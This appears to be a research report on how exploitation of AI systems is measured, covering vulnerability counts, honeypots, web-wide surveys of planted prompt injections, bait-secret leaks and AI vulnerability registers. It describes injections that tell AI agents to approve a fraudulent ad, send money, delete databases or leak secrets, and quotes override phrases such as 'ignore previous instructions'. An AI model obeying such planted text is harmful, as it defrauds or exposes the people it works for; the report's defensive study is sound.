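| Inputs altered to make a model misjudge them | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 17% |

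These figures probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is, because they cover only the companies that had thought about AI reports enough to write something down, fewer than a fifth of the total. Two researchers independently classified 100 passages from the policies and agreed far more often than they would have by chance, so the classification itself seems reliable.

Vendors accept reports more readily when a flaw has a familiar consequence. A researcher who uses prompt injection to read someone else's email can call the result a data breach, and most of these companies would consider the report. A researcher who finds a jailbreak usually can't make that claim, and the report may never lead to a public record that a list of exploited vulnerabilities could use. Even a generous reporting policy mainly brings in flaws that researchers discover, so evidence that criminals had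 used one of them would still have to come from the provider's logs or a victim.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most incidents concerned unsafe or false content, whereas the policies and academic papers focused on technical flaws. Part of this mismatch may arise because the incidents came from a database of reports from journalists, users and researchers, who notice an offensive answer more easily than a silent theft of data. Vendors also tended to add AI to their policies after the research and incidents had appeared.

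## What has been measured about attacks on AI systems

Security companies have counted exploited flaws in AI software, and several teams have counted the instructions that people hide on web pages for AI systems to read. Almost no one has measured successful attacks on models in everyday use, largely because the evidence would be in a provider's logs, as with EchoLeak.

### Exploited flaws in AI software

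Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 28 flaws in AI systems among the 495 added to VulnCheck's exploited list in the first half of the year, or just under 6 per cent. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) puts the share at nearly a third for content management systems, which run websites, almost 14 per cent for devices at the edge of a network, and nearly 9 per cent for operating systems. VulnCheck counts each flaw once, however often attackers use it, so these figures don't measure the share of attacks aimed at AI products.

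The illustrated edition of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 18 AI products or makers, including Langflow, LiteLLM, Ollama, Ray and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people install on their own machines. None of the large hosted assistants, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, is on the list, so the count covers software that outsiders can install and monitor.

VulnCheck itself saw attacks on 10 of the 28 flaws, using decoys that run real, vulnerable copies of the products. For the other 18, it relied on reports from others. Attackers got into its Langflow decoys through two flaws that CISA had not listed. They collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines.

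VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws across all products. AI products account for 16 per cent of those 61 but only 6 per cent of VulnCheck's list. Attackers may be unusually indiscriminate when they attack AI tools, or VulnCheck may have set up a lot of AI decoys.

The shares also depend on who is watching which products. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress websites, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. Garrity links the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to such companies assigning more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins. Seventy-nine organisations were first to report at least one flaw, and none of the six that did so most often specialises in AI products. If a company like Patchstack watched AI software, the AI share might rise even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

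Expel started instead with AI flaws and looked for signs of exploitation. It found exploit evidence for 33 of about 770 CVEs in ten AI tools, which it reports as a headline figure of 4.2 per cent. Expel also gives a total of more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 suppliers, but the percentage was not calculated from that larger total.

| | VulnCheck | Expel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | all flaws newly known to be exploited, January to June 2026 | CVEs of any year in ten AI tools, as of August 2026 |
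| AI flaws counted | 28 | 33 |
| Out of | 495 exploited flaws | about 770 AI flaws |
| What qualifies | evidence of exploitation | the same, or a proof of concept, or a high EPSS score |
| Where Trivy belongs | security tools | AI |

Expel's list of 33 flaws looks more like a shortlist than a count of every flaw that qualified. It has six flaws for Langflow and exactly three for each of the other nine tools, although n8n has 161 CVEs and Ollama has 30. Expel presents these as the "top three" for each tool. A full count by the same rules could be higher.

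A count of flaws used in real attacks would probably be lower. For one flaw in Gradio, a library for building web pages around AI models, Expel's evidence is a known proof of concept and an EPSS score of 85 per cent, which forecasts exploitation but doesn't confirm it. Expel's table of CISA listings contains nine of the 33 flaws, which would be about 1.2 per cent of the 770.

Expel's rate of 4.2 per cent for AI flaws can't be compared with VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent for all software, because VulnCheck's rate, unlike Expel's, excludes flaws that have only a proof of concept. The two rates therefore don't show that attackers are three times as likely to exploit AI flaws. Both are also incomplete, since VulnCheck misses any attack that nobody reported and Expel's percentage leaves out 40 of its 50 suppliers.

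VulnCheck's other well-known figure, 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that AI tools helped to discover, is unrelated to these two. Those flaws were mostly in ordinary products such as Windows and the Linux kernel. OpenClaw is the only product in both of VulnCheck's lists.

### What decoys record

Honeypots show attacks on AI software more directly. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers using the faulty login check in LiteLLM that CISA listed in September. Wiz, a cloud security company, had found the flaw. When LiteLLM failed to validate a caller's token, it treated the caller as a user with no restrictions, so any token worked. The attackers sent the letter "x" as the token and asked the server which models it offered.

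A single log line is enough to identify this attack, because no legitimate customer has "x" as a token. The intruders Wiz describes here did exploit the flaw, but they only looked around a decoy.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoys that imitate AI deployments. Attempts to exploit one LiteLLM flaw began within days of its publication on 10 April. The total is hard to interpret because one scanner can make thousands of attempts. Address counts can also mislead, since six addresses in Sysdig's Langflow study may have belonged to only two attackers.

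Some attackers probe AI systems with prompts that look harmless. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) describes a campaign that GreyNoise recorded, in which attackers sent "hi" 32,716 times and asked how many states there are in the United States. They were probably trying to learn which model answered without setting off an alarm.

GreyNoise recognised the campaign because the prompts came from two internet addresses that it already associated with the exploitation of more than 200 vulnerabilities. A defender who saw only the text of the prompts would have had no reason to suspect them. Under CISA's rules, the probing would not count even as attempted exploitation because it was reconnaissance.

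### Hidden instructions on web pages

Indirect prompt injection requires text for a model to read, and the public web is the easiest place to look for this text. Finding such text shows that somebody planted it. The text becomes an attempted attack when an AI system reads it, and it does harm only if the system follows the instructions and can do something damaging.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to assess whether each match belonged naturally on the page. People then checked the results.

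Much of what remained was not criminal. Some website owners planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a small number of instructions to steal data or delete the user's files. It judged them crude and unlikely to work, and at least one was a website owner's experiment. It did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

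The best-known result is Google's finding that detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The selection of sites in the archive may also have changed between the two snapshots. Google interprets the rise as growing interest among attackers. This is plausible, but the figure measures planted text, including pranks and experiments.

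*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports how often prompt injections appear on public web pages. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot (about 1.2 billion addresses) for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches in groups or one by one. Fewer than half of the matches were real injections, and most of the rest were text about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in every 124,000 pages searched.

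They then used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find more examples, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted these by apparent purpose, sometimes giving one injection more than one label:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
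| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Only the last row resembles EchoLeak, and nine of that row's 13 cases were attempts to extract only the system's hidden instructions. Another 157 injections, classed as disruption in the table, contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

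Website operators had planted about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites, usually to annoy or repel programs that collect their content. This fits a broad definition of an attack because the programs' owners haven't agreed to it, but few people would want a warning list to treat a website's defence against scraping as a criminal campaign. Less than 2 per cent of the injections were in comments or other user posts, where an attacker could reach the readers of somebody else's site.

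The researchers also measured whether models obey such text. In 5,200 trials, they gave 13 models 100 of the injections in four formats and asked for a summary of the page. By their count, the injections succeeded in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 3.9 per cent when the page was reduced to plain text and 1.1 per cent when its HTML code was intact, probably because the code shows that the instruction was hidden. Small models given plain text obeyed 8 per cent of the time.

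Some of the low rates are misleading. About a quarter of trials on the unprocessed server response ended in errors, generally because the page was too long for the model, so those trials don't show that the model resisted the injection. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

These results come from a laboratory, with no user and nothing to steal. Answering in German counted as a successful attack. Khodayari and colleagues warn that an agent with tools might be more or less vulnerable than a model that only writes summaries.

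Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, used its own records of web activity to describe 12 cases of web pages containing instructions to AI systems, and 22 techniques for writing and hiding those instructions. In the most convincing case, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI advertisement checker to approve it. The attackers hid the text in several ways so that one might work if others failed. Other pages told agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

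The fake shop shows criminal intent much more clearly than most of the pages in the other two studies. Unit 42 says attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but the evidence shows only planted text and perhaps attempts, and Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled a working advertisement checker.

Unit 42 rates each case's severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. By that standard, a website containing the words "delete your database" is critical even if the only AI systems that visit it have no database to delete. Data destruction makes up 14.2 per cent of Unit 42's detections, while destructive commands make up about 1 per cent of those that Khodayari and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from how each team collected and labelled its pages, so neither percentage is a reliable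 estimate for the web as a whole.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified examples from live sites, aimed at committing fraud, destroying data, stealing API keys and disrupting AI services. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several domains, and takes this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95 per cent of cases, but they don't think it proves coordination. Reuse is weak evidence of organised crime because website owners copy each other's anti-scraping tricks.

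Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Their impression that attackers are unsophisticated comes partly from this method, because a skilled attacker would avoid phrases that filters look for. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter, and a search of this kind might well have missed it. The finding that 99 per cent of injections tell the model to abandon its task has the same weakness, since many of the search phrases are themselves instructions to do that.

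The archives also leave out the places where a successful injection would do the most damage. Common Crawl excludes pages behind a login, most social media, and people's email. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both worked through email. The three searches show that data theft through public web pages was rare and crude around the turn of the year, but they did not cover private mailboxes.

### Recorded incidents and practitioners' fears

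The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks of applications built on language models. Security practitioners vote on it, and in August 2026 they put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. OWASP also compared the vote with recorded incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail for its software to classify.

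*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on those counts alone. OWASP says the count understates the risk because companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

OWASP's explanation may be right, but the same numbers would appear if prompt injection were rare, or if it were common and nobody noticed. A record of the attacks that companies had blocked would make it more persuasive. Practitioners' votes did closely match the incident evidence for the disclosure of sensitive information, which came second in OWASP's ranking.

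Classification may account for part of the gap. A prompt injection that leaks data is both an injection and a disclosure, and whoever files the record has to choose one. Microsoft's title for EchoLeak mentions only information disclosure, so a program that sorts records by their descriptions could reasonably classify it as a disclosure. Vulnerability databases also contain flaws that researchers reported but nobody attacked, and a large collection of these reflects what researchers look for more than what criminals do.

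### Why successful attacks leave so little evidence

To establish that a prompt injection worked, an investigator needs to know what the model read and what it did next. The company that runs the model has the best record of both. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that AI providers commonly keep prompts and answers for days, months or indefinitely, partly to watch for abuse. The record may be split among several companies, because a single request can pass through a reseller, a hosting platform, a cloud operator and the model's developer.

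Customers concerned about confidentiality can choose a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is meant to stop providers from storing their data. If a provider honours the setting, it may have no records to examine when a customer asks months later whether an email hijacked their AI assistant.

Providers that have logs have good reasons not to share them. Prompts often contain source code, internal messages and passwords, so sharing the proof of an attack may expose the victim again. Removing the private data may also remove the evidence that would convince an outsider. A provider that admits to a successful attack could face legal claims from the customers whose data it lost, while one that has never investigated can truthfully say it knows of no exploitation.

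Ordinary intrusions, such as those on Ray clusters, leave traces on the victim's own machines. After a prompt injection, the victim may have only the text that caused it, which can be hard to recover. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the injections they identified were invisible to a person viewing the web page. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page and which a screenshot or saved copy would not normally preserve.

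When the same researchers checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the code of web pages were gone. Their archive search suggests more stability, since two-thirds of the pages it covered already carried an injection a year earlier. But it covered only pages that still had an injection in October, so it could not count injections that somebody had planted and removed before then, as a careful attacker would.

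An attacker can make recovery even harder by showing the instructions only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, which Common Crawl would not detect. The fake shop that Unit 42 found used a script to decode some of its instructions after the page loaded, with a delay meant to outlast automated scanners.

Even with the full record, an investigator may struggle to tell a successful attack from an ordinary mistake. If an AI checker approves a fraudulent advertisement that contains hidden text, the text may have caused the approval, or the checker may have made the mistake without it. An assistant that recommends an inferior product could be repeating a planted claim or relying on poor sources. When an agent sends an email or opens a file, it uses its owner's account and permissions, so the company's security software records a permitted action by an authorised user.

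Honeypots are less useful for detecting prompt injection than for detecting attacks on ordinary software. Scanners try every address on the internet, so they soon find a vulnerable copy of Langflow. To catch prompt injections, a company would need an agent that regularly reads what attackers plant, plus a convincing mailbox or account for them to steal from. Attackers would also have to choose that agent, and one who writes to a particular company's staff has no reason to include a decoy.

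### Following bait secrets

Dragos, a cybersecurity company, recently ran an experiment that did not require access to providers' logs. Between July and November 2026, it sent AI providers nearly two million prompts, each containing fake secrets such as passwords, web addresses and keys for Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these secrets, so any use meant somebody had seen the prompt.

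Cybernews reports that bait secrets from at least three providers were used in attempts to break into test systems that Dragos controlled. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. This is much stronger evidence than a scan of web pages, because it shows that attackers obtained and used data. The bait was sent alongside real customers' requests, which the thieves almost certainly copied too.

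The experiment also detected leaks that involved no break-in. Resellers in a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some prompts sent to American providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and one of the bait links appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Customers might object to these leaks, but the leaks would not belong on a list of exploited vulnerabilities because nobody had exploited a vulnerability.

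The break-ins would also be hard to list. When someone tries a stolen key, it shows that a prompt sent to a particular provider was read, but not which weakness let the thief in. Without the provider's help, Dragos could not name a product version or a CVE number. The results also don't show how often such thefts happen, because a thief who copies prompts but never tries the keys leaves no sign.

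The same method could in principle test for prompt injection. A company could put a fake key in a mailbox that its assistant reads, then watch for anyone using it. Any use of the key would prove that it had leaked, but the company would still have to rule out a stolen password or a dishonest employee before attributing the leak to the assistant.

### Wrong targets and code that does not work

Attack records can also be wrong about the target. In March 2025 the security company Veriti reported thousands of attempts to exploit CVE-2024-27564, and news outlets described them as attacks on ChatGPT. The flaw is in pictureproxy.php, part of an independent developer's open-source web page for talking to ChatGPT, and not in OpenAI's service. The original CVE description had called the product "ChatGPT", followed by a code that identifies a version in a public source repository. OpenAI's service has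 no such repository.

The attempts may have been genuine, but anyone who counted them as attacks on ChatGPT would have wrongly attributed a flaw in someone else's program to OpenAI and warned ChatGPT's users about software they had never installed. People running the open-source page might have ignored the warning, assuming OpenAI would deal with it.

A similar problem affects the counts of exploited AI software. Expel files the Trivy flaw under LiteLLM, but VulnCheck classes Trivy as a security tool. The totals are only 28 and 33, so each flaw makes up about 3% of the AI count, and a few doubtful classifications could produce an apparent trend.

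AI-written exploit code that does not work is a newer source of error. Dewhurst told Help Net Security that tens of such programs can appear for a single vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-25089, a flaw in FortiSandbox, Fortinet's product for analysing suspicious files. The programs often name the right product and send requests to the right part of it, so the traffic looks like a real attack.

KEVIntel uses AI to sort the unfamiliar attacks its sensors detect, and a researcher then tries to reproduce them. Signs that an exploit is useless often come from outside the traffic, such as documentation that reads as if an AI model wrote it or an author's history of publishing false exploits.

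CISA accepts failed attempts, so its definition, read literally, might let in a flaw because someone tried to exploit it with code that has never worked against any target. Such an attempt shows that someone wanted to attack, but it would be misleading evidence of the danger. Most AI software has only a handful of recorded attacks, so a few people running the same broken program could make up a large part of the data.

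## Registers of AI vulnerabilities and incidents that already exist

Four registers come closest to a list of exploited AI vulnerabilities. Non-profit groups run the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database. MITRE runs ATLAS, a reference work on attacks against AI systems. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees CAIVD, a database of flaws in AI products. None of the four requires evidence of exploitation for an entry.

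### AVID after its rebuild

AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit. Contributors submit weaknesses in AI systems, and each published record has an identifier and a short description. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 "vulnerabilities" on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten "reports", which describe concrete cases. Five of the reports came in during 2022, three in 2023 and two in 2025.

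The project has since rebuilt the database. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI, which covers generative models, hosted assistants, developer tools and agents. Some reports are CVE records about AI software, which the team took from security digests and a site that tracks OpenClaw. Others are results from tools such as garak, which sends hostile prompts to a model and records its responses. Wiz, The Browser Company and the security firm Mindgard reported a few failures themselves.

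Much of the growth came from imported records, which contain little evidence of attacks. A CVE record shows that a flaw exists, and a garak result shows that a tester made a model misbehave.

Majumdar also explains that the AI Vulnerability Database will add no new "vulnerabilities" for now, because the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. In the meantime, all new submissions become reports.

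### Incidents and attack techniques

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, whose editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Krawczyk and colleagues cite as examples a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a "flash crash", and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. According to an MIT tracker that processes the database, it had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident.

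Almost every entry names the system, its alleged deployer and the people harmed. Annotators can add other labels, including one for an attacker's intent, but these are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports lack them. Readers therefore cannot simply filter for deliberate attacks.

A labelling scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts something as an AI harm only if there is someone who was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. An event can meet these criteria without an attacker or a vulnerability. Another scheme, which classifies the technical causes of failures, lets annotators record their confidence and quote the text that supports their judgement. A known-exploited list could usefully adopt this practice, since readers of CISA's catalogue cannot see the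 evidence behind an entry.

MITRE organises ATLAS by attack method, as it does the older ATT&CK reference for ordinary computer networks. ATLAS describes techniques such as poisoning a model's training data and illustrates them with case studies. MITRE labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise, meaning a demonstration by researchers or a company's own testers.

ATLAS has dozens of case studies. Krawczyk and colleagues cite two larger numbers, but neither is a count of ATLAS's own incidents. One comes from a study of 89 real-world attack scenarios that drew on both ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, and the other from an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset that bears ATLAS's name.

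MITRE also accepts incident reports about any AI system through a separate form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eleven other reporting forms and found it the longest, with 53 fields, 15 of them required. Reporters cannot stay anonymous. MITRE shares reports with other organisations, but the form does not lead to public disclosure. MITRE might therefore collect good evidence of attacks that the editor of a public list would never see.

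### China's two databases

CAIVD opened on 12 December 2025, according to the financial news service 智通財經 (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, built it to collect and verify flaws in AI products and press their makers to fix them.

CAIVD is part of an older system. When the ministry opened its first four vulnerability websites in 2021, one of them took reports on AI products, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches websites reporting cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. Chinese rules also require makers to report flaws to the ministry's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) within two days, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. A maker must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw, its potential harm and how far that harm could spread.

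This gives the ministry a supply of reports that AVID has never had. But the duty applies to flaws, and the required details do not include whether anyone has attacked the product.

The ministry's public notices are practical but can be hard to interpret. In July 2026 NVDB issued a warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*. According to the warning, a built-in monitoring mechanism could send a user's region and identity to remote servers without consent. NVDB listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected and told users to uninstall or upgrade them and monitor outgoing connections.

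The notice therefore listed a product, a version range and a remedy, but the only attacker it implied was the maker itself. It also came soon after Alibaba reportedly banned its staff from using the tool, which had features that could help identify users linked to China. A state register can have both political and technical purposes, and a foreign reader would struggle to tell how much each contributed here.

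China's second database, the National AI Security Vulnerability Database (AIVD), belongs to a different part of the state. A centre under the Ministry of State Security runs its parent, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD), as Bitsight's *Red Vulns Rising* explains. On 2 April 2026, CNNVD reported a surge in AI-related flaws over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). CNNVD started AIVD that April.

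The organisers of a security conference in Chongqing published the list of AIVD's first technical support firms on 22 September, according to 华龙网's *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞 院士专家来渝论道* (2026). One of them, Venustech, submits and verifies flaws, assesses them routinely and helps with emergency response, according to its statement in 新浪网's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026). State security has used companies this way before. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, counts 151 cybersecurity companies that must supply flaws to one of state security's databases.

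Many other Chinese vulnerability reports go through commercial platforms. On 10 November NVDB and 17 other platforms, including ones run by Alibaba Cloud and the security company 360, signed a code of conduct for collecting, assessing, handling and publishing flaws, according to IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

The table compares the four main registers.

| | AVID | AI Incident Database | MITRE ATLAS | CAIVD |
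|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | report of a flaw or failure | alleged harm or near-harm | attack technique, with case studies | flaw in an AI product |
| Who submits | researchers, companies, the project's import tools | anyone, anonymously if they wish | researchers and companies, under their own names | makers, who must report flaws to the ministry |
| Checking | the project's team curates; imports rely on their source | editors group reports; the harm need only be alleged | MITRE edits the case studies | CAICT is to verify flaws |
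| Size and activity | 50 older records, 277 new ones; releases planned every week or two | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 | dozens of case studies | opened December 2025; no count announced at launch |
| Is use by an attacker recorded? | not routinely | in an optional label, often blank | yes, for case studies labelled as incidents | not in the ministry's Claude Code notice |

### Two entries that fall short of proof

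AVID-2025-R0002 concerns a small language model, available on Hugging Face, that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its judgement of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on which country was named. A tweet showed this in March 2022 with India and Iraq, and the model's documentation now lists it as a known bias. AVID's editors filed the record under ethics, as a problem of discrimination and group fairness.

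The record describes a real fault, but it names no attacker, targeted system or date of attack. Investigating the model further would not reveal any, because the bias affects everyone's sentences. There would be evidence of exploitation only if somebody used the bias against a particular system and left a record of doing so. For example, a film distributor might plant country names in reviews to lower a rival's automated score.

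AVID's newer entries are closer to security flaws. AVID-2026-R0018 describes a prompt injection that lets an attacker run code through GPT Academic, an open-source interface to language models. An attacker could use it against a server, but to count the record as proof of exploitation, an editor would need a dated, witnessed log of an attempt on a real installation or a honeypot.

ATLAS has a case study of ShadowRay, the campaign against Ray clusters that Oligo reported in 2024. MITRE labels the case study an incident. It names CVE-2023-48022, notes that Anyscale disputes the flaw, and breaks the attack into steps. Unlike the two AVID entries, it records the actions of real attackers.

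Even so, the case study is not independent proof, because its evidence comes from Oligo, including the weak claim that attacks went on for seven months. An editor would have to check Oligo's report for the earliest confirmed break-in. A list entry would also need the condition that makes a cluster vulnerable and the action that removes it. The case study omits these details because MITRE wrote it to explain how the attack worked.

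### The 2024 proposal for AI-CVE numbers

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed a database also called AIVD, unrelated to the Chinese one. The paper argued that the CVE programme and the US National Vulnerability Database suit static faults in code but lack ways to describe faults that come from training data or from how a model behaves. Each AI flaw would get an "AI-CVE" number and a record with 15 fields, including the model's details, root cause, severity, affected products and remedy.

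They also proposed a separate catalogue with four classes of weakness: poor input checking, poor data filtering, learning methods that are easy to mislead, and weak privacy protection. Severity scores would change as a model learned, because a fixed score might soon be out of date. They left open how often to recalculate the scores and how to keep them comparable between industries.

The sample entry describes a membership inference attack, which reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data and observes how their answers differ between training examples and new ones. The attacker then looks for the same difference in the target's answers. If the training data came from a hospital, this could reveal that somebody was a patient there. The entry rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and lists Google's and Amazon's machine learning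 services as affected.

The entry's "exploitability" field records what an attacker would need, in this case some knowledge of the training data, repeated access to the model and answers that include full probability scores. The "status" field shows whether the flaw is patched. None of the 15 fields records whether anyone has carried out the attack, so a critical entry might describe an attack carried out only in a laboratory.

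The sample also shows how hard it is for outsiders to describe a hosted model. It lists Facebook as the creator of a model offered by Google and Amazon, and handwritten digits as its training data. These details probably come from the original researchers' experiments, since Google and Amazon would not normally disclose how their models were built.

AI-CVE numbers never came into general use. The CVE programme kept numbering AI flaws and began drafting guidance on them, although NVIDIA and others still dispute whether models should have numbers at all. AVID might have adopted a new numbering system when it rebuilt, but it imported ordinary CVE records instead. However, other researchers have since repeated the proposal's request for precise details about the affected model.

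### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws, after AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to report a flaw that affected several companies. The answer was often to fill in several different forms. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only three let reporters stay anonymous, eight shared reports with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53.

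FLARE-AI begins with questions that classify the problem, then shows only the fields that apply. A reporter sees between 17 and 30 fields, six of which are required. FLARE-AI then produces a standard machine-readable file, which reporters can download and send themselves or have FLARE-AI send to several developers, coordinators and registers at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports may need to reach several organisations because a flaw in one model can quietly recur in dozens of products built on the same technology.

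Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA, MITRE and the group behind AVID. In some sessions, security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had already found, and the team revised the form in response to their comments. These sessions were a reasonable test of whether people can complete the form, but they do not show whether it leads developers to fix flaws faster or brings in reports that nobody would otherwise have made.

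Developers in the consultation said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product) and sometimes the user's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name. A known-exploited list would need the same details, because an attack that works on Claude inside a coding tool may fail on Anthropic's own website.

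FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including ones that have not yet caused harm. It defines an incident as a real event that led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, so talking a chatbot into breaking its rules may count as one. An editor compiling a known-exploited list from its reports would have to pick out the attacks and ask for evidence.

### What held the registers back

The non-profit registers depend on people who gain little from contributing. Majumdar writes that almost all of AVID's early submitters struggled with its long submission form. AVID now has a tool that drafts a report from a single web address. The tool will probably bring in more records, but it can only restructure published information, and the scarce evidence about AI attacks is in private logs.

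Many of the AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of CISA or MITRE. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them. A shorter form would make reports easier to submit, but recipients want more detail than reporters want to give. MITRE's form collects more kinds of information than AVID's and takes volunteers much more work to fill out.

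CNVD, an older database run by China's internet emergency response team, had a similar problem. The Atlantic Council describes a decline there and suggests that the team was probably waiting for a patch before publishing each flaw. Reporting to CNVD was also voluntary, and the think tank considers its value unclear. A voluntary AI list that waited for fixes might do no better, since many AI flaws have no complete fix.

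A register that mixes security flaws with other problems is hard to use even when it has many entries. AVID's older records include bias and poor performance alongside security attacks, and the project's original scheme classed all of them as risks. That made sense for auditors, who want to know everything that could go wrong with a model. But a security team with two days to spare needs to know which vulnerabilities criminals are exploiting, and records of biased output don't help with that.

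No agency or company has to act on an entry in AVID, the AI Incident Database or ATLAS. An error in AVID therefore does much less harm than one in CISA's binding catalogue, and few people will spend a day verifying a record that doesn't affect anyone's plans. Longpre and colleagues also found that AVID and the AI Incident Database do not coordinate with other organisations, so a maker might never hear of a report about its product.

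CAIVD is a partial exception, since makers have a legal duty to report and CAICT's job is to press them for fixes, but the public still sees mostly advice. Duties to report to a government can bring in evidence, but they do not by themselves produce a list that defenders elsewhere can use.

### The case for a broad scope

A narrow register, which accepts only attacks, requires people to know whether an attacker caused the problem they are reporting, and often they don't. If an assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger, it may have followed a hidden instruction or misunderstood its user. A user who isn't sure which happened will probably not report it, and the same instruction may appear in someone else's mailbox a month later. A broad register keeps the first report, and an investigator can reclassify it once the second arrives.

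Accidents and attacks can also involve the same product and call for the same precautions. In March 2026 China's emergency response team warned about hidden instructions on web pages, misread user requests, malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities in connection with the agent OpenClaw, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Limiting what the agent can reach would reduce the damage from all four. Someone deciding whether to let OpenClaw read company email has good reason to consider its mistakes as well as attacks on it.

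If every register covered only security, some harms would have no register. The case of the man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error matters even without a hacker, because a nearby police force may be about to buy the same system. The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would improve the tracking of security and safety incidents together.

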